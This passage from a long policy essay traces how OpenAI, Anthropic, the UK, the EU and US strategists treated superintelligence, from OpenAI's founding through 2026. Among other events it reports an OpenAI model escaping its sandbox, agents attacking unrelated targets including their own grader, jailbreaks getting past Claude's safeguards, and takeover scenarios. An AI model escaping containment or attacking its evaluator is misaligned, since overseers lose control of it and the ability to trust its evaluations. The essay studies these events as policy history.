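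These messages are hard to read as marketing because the founders were arguing in private. They fought over control as though whoever controlled the first AGI might control everything, which is the one-owner conception of superintelligence. They also had ordinary motives. In a 2017 entry in his work journals, which came out in the litigation, Brockman asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars.

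Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning itself into a business. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, so no court has decided whether the founders broke their promise. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) notes that an antitrust question remained open. By the time of the verdict, OpenAI was a public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation, and investors valued it at $852 billion.

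### Leaving to build it more carefully

Dario Amodei led much of the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough. They were making the same argument about OpenAI that OpenAI's founders had made about Google in 2015.

Anthropic did hold back at first. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, explaining later that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks, and Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023. By waiting, Anthropic gave up an early lead and probably delayed this competition by a few months.

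That same spring, Anthropic predicted in a fundraising pitch obtained by the news site TechCrunch that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Although the company was writing publicly about not accelerating the field, an investor could easily have read the pitch as a plan to beat competitors.

In late March 2023, Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, about two weeks after registering a new AI company, xAI.

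### Superalignment, and superintelligence "in a few thousand days"

In May 2023 OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They suggested an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee projects above a certain capability, and an agreed limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year. They also restated the argument of 2015, writing that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

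The proposal exempted weaker systems, including everything OpenAI was selling. The year before, OpenAI had told European officials, in a document that *Time* later obtained, that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The two positions are consistent if you think that only future systems are dangerous, but they also fit OpenAI's commercial interests.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to keep a superintelligence aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers intend. OpenAI said that superintelligence could arrive that decade, that it could lead to human extinction, and that nobody yet knew how to control one. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This promise is the best test from those years of whether OpenAI's idea of superintelligence affected its decisions,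 because every team at the company wanted computing power.

OpenAI did not keep its commitment to the Superalignment team. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within days the company dissolved the team, less than a year into its planned four years. Former staff told Fortune that the team never received the promised 20% of computing power and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups. That may be true, but it is harder to verify than a fixed share of computing power.

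A month later Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only intended product was a safe superintelligence. He planned to sell nothing in the meantime, to shield the work from commercial pressure. By April 2025 investors valued the company at $32 billion.

Altman's public writing, meanwhile, became much more cheerful. In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which would mean 2030 to 2032 if "a few" is two or three. In *Reflections* (January 2025), he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was turning to superintelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that "the takeoff has started". He still listed alignment as a problem to solve, but he now presented superintelligence, which he had earlier described as the greatest threat to humanity, as mostly good news.

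Altman also changed his mind about regulation. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He wanted less regulation than he had in 2015, even though he now expected superhuman machines within years rather than decades. His beliefs about the danger don't easily explain this change on their own. Competition from China and the large sums he had raised from investors may have contributed.

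In October 2025 Altman announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, adding that OpenAI might totally fail. Good's intelligence explosion starts with such a system. A company that took Good's proviso about control seriously would want to solve the control problem before building one, but OpenAI had already closed the team it had given a deadline to solve it.

### The pauses of 2026

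In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a system. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the pause on 18 August. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI as wanting somebody else to intervene. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Altman then told a meeting of the whole company that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Remarks to the whole company are not fully private, but Altman made these before he could have been reacting to Amodei.

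In January, Amodei called the arrival of such power "turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI was speeding up the development of AI. His second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

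Amodei proposed first giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would take outside evaluators too. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Amodei thought companies might need antitrust waivers before they could coordinate, while Altman saw no need to wait for them.

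Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would not address Amodei's first worry, AI that improves AI, because that happens inside the laboratory before any customer sees it.

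Amodei may have had a commercial motive for proposing that AI companies slow down together, since such a rule benefits whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading at the time and preparing to list its shares, having told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. But a company that only wanted to advertise would hardly need to let outsiders watch it train its models. In October, Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

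On 30 November both companies published again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation and said Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Business Standard reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and that Amodei presented all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

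Amodei also proposed that a much more capable model should wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days. The gap shows roughly how far a company with competitors will act on its beliefs. Amodei can answer that a company that waits alone falls behind, while a law would make its competitors wait too. Altman used the same reasoning about Google in 2015.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might slip out of human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. The Superalignment team had assumed the opposite, that solving alignment would make superintelligence safe to build. Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence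 than build it in a way that gave up human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The argument in 2015 was that refusing to build superintelligence achieves nothing, because somebody else will build it. Either Altman and Brockman no longer believe this, or they are counting on an agreement to stop others from building it. The agreement is the weak part of their proposal. They propose measuring capability by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen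 to a company that ignored it.

The pauses of 2026 are better evidence than any essay that the companies believe their own warnings, but still fairly weak. OpenAI says that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at a "real competitive cost", and it probably did. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to pause. Its agents had broken out of their test environments, which might have led its lawyers to recommend a pause anyway. It was also short of computing power, and Siddiqui reports that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence, since Amodei says no incident prompted it. It came in the month of a record stock-market listing, when investors might have been expected to object, although the shares were up about 10% on the day he announced it.

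### Did the careful builders speed up the race?

In 2015 Altman and Musk were worried about one company, Google. By 2024 Google's rivals included OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, all founded by people who had said in public that superintelligence could be a catastrophe. Each of these companies could truthfully tell its staff that others would build superintelligence anyway, partly because the other companies on this list had been founded.

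OpenAI also sped up its competitors. Its researchers, Amodei among them, published evidence in 2020 that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, which showed every rival where to spend its money. ChatGPT then pushed Google to release products it had been holding back. Some of this would have happened without OpenAI. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and chips were getting cheaper for everyone. Nobody can measure how much difference the careful entrants made, but they seem likely to have brought powerful AI forward, perhaps by a few years.

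OpenAI argued in 2023 that starting early is safer. If laboratories build powerful systems while chips are scarce, it said, progress has to be gradual and society can adapt, whereas progress could be sudden if they start later, when chips are abundant. This is a serious argument, but Altman weakened it by seeking enormous sums to build more chips, which would reduce the scarcity it depends on.

Amodei's reply is more candid, admitting in the second essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field". But he wants a "race to the top", in which a leading company makes good practices normal, and denies that Anthropic's purpose is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those firms then take much more interest in those practices. Some outside evidence supports this. Anthropic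 published a policy in September 2023 tying safeguards to its models' capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within nine months. Altman also matched the promise on evaluators in a day.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices but doubts that the benefit outweighs the harm. He argues that rivals also copy Anthropic's speed, so if the practices are inadequate, the world gets a faster race without enough protection. He also cites Amodei's concession that a company can set an example from second place, which would give Anthropic most of the benefit with less of the acceleration.

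Amodei also argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn about the dangers from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, so a year or two gained now could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible for research on the models themselves. But most of what he is now asking for is evaluators, laws and tighter security, which governments and companies could have put in place in 2023 with the models that existed then.

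## Sunak and von der Leyen: leaders who took their forecasts from industry

Britain set up a team to test frontier AI models in 2023, when hardly any other government employed people who could do this, but it still has no law on frontier AI. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister at the time, had been listening to the heads of the companies that such a law would regulate.

### Sunak and the three chief executives

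On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the joint statement in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and voluntary measures the companies were considering. The executives agreed to work with a new government taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. Six days later all three signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

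Sunak quoted that sentence at the Royal Society on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) described an extreme and very unlikely case in which people lose all control over AI, because of a type "sometimes referred to as 'super intelligence'". He added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen.

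One reason Sunak gave for acting anyway was that so many of the biggest AI developers were warning that their own technology is dangerous. Leaders, he argued, have a responsibility to take them seriously. He also had the government's own risk analysis, published that day, which included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports experts' complaints that he was still too focused on speculative catastrophes. That criticism is a little unfair, because the speech mentions superintelligence only briefly, after weapons, terrorism, fraud and child abuse images.

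At the time, only the developers were testing their models, and Sunak said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He announced a government AI Safety Institute to test new models for risks ranging from bias to loss of control.

A week later he hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of control. The declaration was not binding and did not use the word "superintelligence". The summit also produced a plan for an international scientific report, led by the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and a voluntary agreement that governments could test models before release. Sunak ended the second day by interviewing Elon Musk on stage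 in London.

Sunak also had ordinary reasons for all this. He had to fight an election within fifteen months, and parts of the speech advertised Britain's tax and visa rules to investors. Since October 2025 he has been a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, with the fees going to charity. The jobs don't show that he shaped policy to please either company. Still, it is hard to see why he would have hired people to test chatbots for loss of control if he only wanted investment, so he seems to have taken the idea at least somewhat seriously.

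### The law that didn't follow

Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate", partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This is a good argument against detailed technical standards but a poor one against simply requiring companies to hand over new models for testing, because testing is how a government would come to understand them. Without that requirement, the institute depended on the companies' goodwill. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that several had released new models without giving the institute the early access it expected.

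Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Later that month the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government remained committed to AI legislation. PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) was still calling for the bill in September 2025. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked for a timetable, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not speculate about future sessions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By July 2026 ministers answered questions about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth" bill (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill.

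Two governments from different parties have declined to legislate, so Sunak's views can't be the whole explanation. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, citing a *Guardian* investigation, reports concerns about industry lobbying and pressure from the United States.

### The campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, mostly without introductions. It asked them to sign a statement that calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and demands binding regulation of the most powerful AI. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the group had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of those supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and made up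 about 6% of the two houses. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The most recent figure, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, is only "over 125".

Viscount Camrose, who was Sunak's AI minister, is listed on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. In Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), he tells the Lords that the technology is moving "far faster than anyone has expected". Sunak's government wouldn't rush to regulate AI, but Camrose now wants regulation.

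He was speaking on 8 January 2026, in the first of two Lords debates that month. Lord Fairfax of Cameron had asked how ministers would keep advanced AI controllable, and he cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight (Hansard, 2026). One peer, in a passage reproduced by Westminster Brief, wanted Britain to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil and to champion an international prohibition. The same peer recommended *Ex Machina* (2014), a film in which a robot manipulates a visitor into releasing it from its maker's house, to explain why nobody could simply switch a superintelligence off. The plot closely resembles Vinge's thought experiment about the prisoner and the slow-thinking masters.

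On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence and, according to Hansard, thanked ControlAI for its support. The government answered that Britain would best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). OpenAI's founders made much the same argument about their company in 2015. The argument is weaker for Britain because its best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google.

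In September Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development of superintelligence, restrict work leading up to it, and start negotiations on an international agreement, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Like its American counterpart in the Senate, it has little chance of passing. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) adds that ministers will not support the bill but are exploring narrower national security measures.

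Sobel and ControlAI have also proposed an amendment to a cyber-security bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because this definition is based on the damage a system can do, it might cover a swarm of fairly ordinary hacking agents but would exclude a machine far cleverer than any person that was safely under control. That probably suits a shutdown power, since there would be no time in an emergency to measure a system's intelligence. The definition would be less useful for a ban on building superintelligence, because a company could promise that its own system would stay under control.

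### "Already next year"

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took a forecast about timing from industry. In February 2025, she told the AI summit in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). On 20 May, at a conference on the EU budget, she said "we" instead of "some". When the EU negotiated its current budget, she said, it had not thought AI would come close to human reasoning until about 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year".

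The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the estimate. About three months later, the Commission replied that the estimate rested on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reports that the reply named Amodei, Altman, Bengio, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The reply also contained a link to ChatGPT, and the council complained to the European Ombudsman that officials had used a chatbot to write the reply. If they did, officials may have found these names in the autumn, and the speechwriter may not have read their work in the spring.

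On 10 November, 73 scientists published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the claim, and more than 200 people had signed within a week. The signatories called the claim unscientific and described the executives' statements as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology", in a passage quoted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025). That passage names Amodei, Huang and Altman but leaves out Bengio, the source least convenient for the argument. It also mentions "superintelligence", a word von der Leyen had not used in the disputed sentence, which was about human reasoning and so closer to AGI. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) repeats the mistake.

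The Commission's spokesperson replied that it was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The reply is much more cautious than the May speech. An ordinary listener would have heard the speech as a prediction, although a system can approach human reasoning without reaching it.

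The prediction may not have changed the budget. In the full speech, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen gives AI as one example of why the EU should not fix 90% of its spending years ahead. Floods, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine support the same argument even without the AI example.

The forecasts are more likely to have affected technology policy. In Paris, von der Leyen also announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) note that the Commission's AI Continent plan describes an expected leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence" with the next models, and that the EU aims to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. They think this speculation will use up the public's money, electricity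 and water. They may be right, but the EU also wanted to depend less on American suppliers, and would probably have built many of the data centres for that reason.

### How the forecast turned out

"Next year" was 2026, and the forecast has proved more accurate than its critics expected. After this year's results in mathematics and software, it is hard to deny that AI approaches human reasoning in those fields. But AI does not yet reason as reliably as a competent adult across everyday work. Von der Leyen never said whether she meant particular fields or everyday work in general, so both her critics and her defenders can claim to have been right.

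CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* says the signatories stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That claim was already too strong when they wrote it, because in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Competition problems are a narrow test of reasoning, but these results gave the predictions some empirical support.

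The scientists' criticism of von der Leyen's sources was stronger, because better ones existed. The first full edition of Bengio's international report, published in January 2025, said that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The second date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Von der Leyen could have said that experts' forecasts had shortened sharply and that some experts thought very capable AI might be close. That would have supported a flexible budget just as well, without prompting calls for a retraction.

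### The case for asking the companies, and the case against

Heads of government usually can't check what they hear about AI. The people building the next model know the most about it, but they have also raised a great deal of money by promising that it will be extraordinary.

Leaders still have good reasons to listen to AI executives. The executives see models months before anyone else does, and they know how much computing power they have ordered for the next ones. Denuit reports in *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic* that in May 2026 the Commission learned technical details about the hacking abilities of a new Anthropic model from a company briefing. Refusing that briefing because Anthropic sells AI would have been foolish. A warning can also work against a company's interests, since a prime minister who hears that a product might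 end civilisation may decide to ban it. The executives' short timelines have also held up better so far than a forecast of 2050.

However, a product that sounds frightening also sounds powerful, which may appeal to investors. The executives also choose what to show a visiting minister. The three executives can be sincere and still be a biased sample, because people who think superintelligence is a century away rarely start companies to build it.

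How far to trust AI executives depends on the question. An executive who describes what a model did in last week's tests is reporting something he knows and others can later check. When he gives a date for human-level AI, he is making an informed guess and has a stake in the answer. When he argues about whether Parliament should regulate his company, he is lobbying. Von der Leyen relied on the companies for a date for human-level AI. Sunak relied on them mostly for a description of the danger, which independent scientists shared, although he also accepted a voluntary remedy that suited the companies.

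Turning to sources outside the industry doesn't solve the problem by itself. ControlAI sells no AI, but it still wants something from the parliamentarians it briefs. Academic research can be wrong too. Science|Business reports that the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, appeared to rely on a discredited study when she claimed that AI boosts patents, and that the article the Commission gave as its source did not mention AI's effect on patents.

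Von der Leyen has since moved closer to industry. In June 2026 the Commission confirmed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as its envoy for industrial AI. Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reports that 41 members of the European Parliament raised concerns about the appointment. In *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), The Good Lobby asks her to cancel it.

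### What a government with its own testers can do

The British institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, gives ministers advisers whose pay doesn't depend on what they conclude. These advisers can report problems that a company's chief executive is unlikely to raise first. In November 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart published their tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the British testers found that known tricks routinely got past the model's safeguards.

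The institute isn't fully independent of the industry. Some of its senior researchers came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and it tests models because their makers let it. Its tests also measure what a model can do now, not when superintelligence will arrive. Baroness Berger, who leads the ControlAI campaign in the Lords, asked the government on 3 February 2026 when that would be. Lord Leong replied, according to Hansard, that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and then mentioned the institute's work on risks. More than two years after Sunak announced the institute, ministers were still quoting unnamed experts on the date. Testing successive models does show how fast they are improving, though, which is a better basis for a forecast than a chief executive's speech.

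The EU, by contrast, has legal powers over the makers of the largest models but has been short of people who can examine a model. The AI Act gives the Commission these powers, which since August 2026 have included the power to fine. In July the Commission set up a team of 38 to deal with AI risks (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The team also needs models to test, and the leading developers are mostly American. In June US authorities made Anthropic block access to its latest models on national security grounds (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*). Von der Leyen, sitting with Amodei and other technology leaders at the G7 summit, could only ask for partnership.

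## The race to superintelligence in American strategy

Sunak treated superintelligence as a remote danger that a government should learn to measure. Many strategists in Washington see it as a prize, and fear that the country that comes second may never recover. They apply Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage to countries.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, gave the fullest version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published on 4 June 2024. He predicted AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon after. Fortune (2025) compares his aim to that of George Kennan, the American diplomat whose 1946 "Long Telegram" alerted Washington's elite to the Soviet threat.

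In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human scientists, might fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. He compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of twenty or thirty years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress is very fast.

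But Iraq had no nuclear weapons and China has hundreds, so Aschenbrenner also has to claim that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

He then argues that China could catch up. It can make AI chips that cost only two or three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and in the past decade it has added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal the best algorithms, because American laboratories guard them badly. If China won the race, its leader could command a robot army and police force that would never join a coup, so his rule might become permanent.

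The last step in Aschenbrenner's argument is that a larger lead would give America more time for safety. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, but with a two-month lead it would have to keep going. He doesn't expect a treaty to help, because either side could gain a huge advantage by secretly breaking it. He would offer China a deal only once China knew it was going to lose.

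He argues for a large American lead, which doesn't necessarily require moving faster. Better security in the laboratories, the measure he calls most urgent, would increase the lead without speeding anyone up. People who repeat the argument as "we must beat China" often leave this out. They also tend to leave out how AGI leads to superintelligence. In his argument, the race is to AGI but the military advantage comes from superintelligence, so AGI is worth racing for only if an intelligence explosion soon follows.

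Aschenbrenner also wanted the largest computing clusters built in America rather than in "dictatorships that offer easy money". In the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presented this as a forecast but also called it the only sane option.

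By late 2026 the laboratories were still private companies. The government's policy on computing clusters was the opposite of what Aschenbrenner had recommended. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes that in May 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to export advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Sacks and Aschenbrenner agreed about the race but not about where the chips should go, so belief in a race doesn't settle much policy by itself.

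In August 2024, Lawfare pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions for an investment fund based on his thesis, and questioned the assumptions behind his timeline. Fortune reports that the fund held $1.5 billion by October 2025. The fund gives him a financial reason to promote his forecast, but it also suggests that he believes it. Nobody can judge his date for AGI until the end of 2027, though this year's results in mathematics and software make it look less outlandish.

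### A Manhattan Project under the name of AGI

Five months after the essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something very like The Project. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's top priority rating for the supplies those companies need, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, approved the report.

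The recommendation defines AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people in every cognitive domain and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half of this definition describes AGI as most people use the term, but the second half describes superintelligence, and is stricter than Bostrom's definition, which covers only "practically every field". A member of Congress who read the recommendation quickly might have thought it was about a machine only as capable as a skilled person.

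The report's introduction gives little sign that China is close to such a machine or trying to build one. It lists AI, along with batteries and aviation, among the industries China seeks to dominate.

Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the administration wanted to regulate AI much. But supporting competition with China is much easier than voting for a new federal programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and a year after the report Congress had not created it.

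The original Manhattan Project is also an awkward precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one, but the American project continued anyway.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts much of Aschenbrenner's first premise but rejects his conclusion. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which sold data and software to AI developers and the Pentagon. They define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's meaning. They describe the commission's plan as a race to superintelligence, although the commission's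 own term was AGI.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, the others would try to stop that country from building it. A Manhattan Project for superintelligence would need huge data centres that satellites can see. Rivals might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It argues that MAIM already exists in outline and recommends making it more stable, for example by telling rivals in advance which projects would provoke an attack. It also recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making more chips in the United States. It rejects a moratorium on superintelligence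 unless there is a way to verify it.

Aschenbrenner sees the same danger, and in a footnote he expects a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's clusters before the enemy pulls too far ahead. He treats this as a reason to win the race quickly and guard the data centres, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a reason not to start the race.

MAIM would be harder to operate than nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but an AI project that is becoming dangerous may look much like one that is training an ordinary chatbot. A country could therefore start a war by attacking a harmless project, or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which treats MAIM as an alternative to racing, adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. The security measures that Aschenbrenner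 wants would bring that situation closer.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers such critics by arguing that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to build a stable system around the threat. That seems right if leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, but otherwise they have no reason to bomb another country's data centres.

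No government has announced MAIM as its policy. But governments already spy on and hack each other, so they could practise parts of it without formally adopting it.

### Vance reads *AI 2027*

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story about the same race. An American company automates its own research while a Chinese competitor stays a few months behind. In one ending, the Americans press on, partly because China is so close, and the AI kills everyone. In the other, they slow down, solve enough of the control problem to survive, and leave a small committee with enormous power. The scenario is about superintelligence in the full sense. It doesn't propose a policy, but few readers would finish it wanting AI development to speed up.

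Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government might have to call for a pause if AI began to escape human control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some readers were disappointed that he had raised China, while others were impressed that a vice president would discuss a pause. Both reactions are fair, because Vance accepted that control could be a problem but gave the race as the reason America might be unable to do anything about it.

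Policy did not change afterwards. Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'* reports that Vance told the radio host Glenn Beck in an interview that America was ahead of China in AI and that dominance in AI was critical for defence.

Kokotajlo's team has since published a proposal as well, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it calls for a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Under the plan, superintelligence would arrive in 2040, after about ten years of work on alignment and on spreading its power widely.

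### The Genesis Mission

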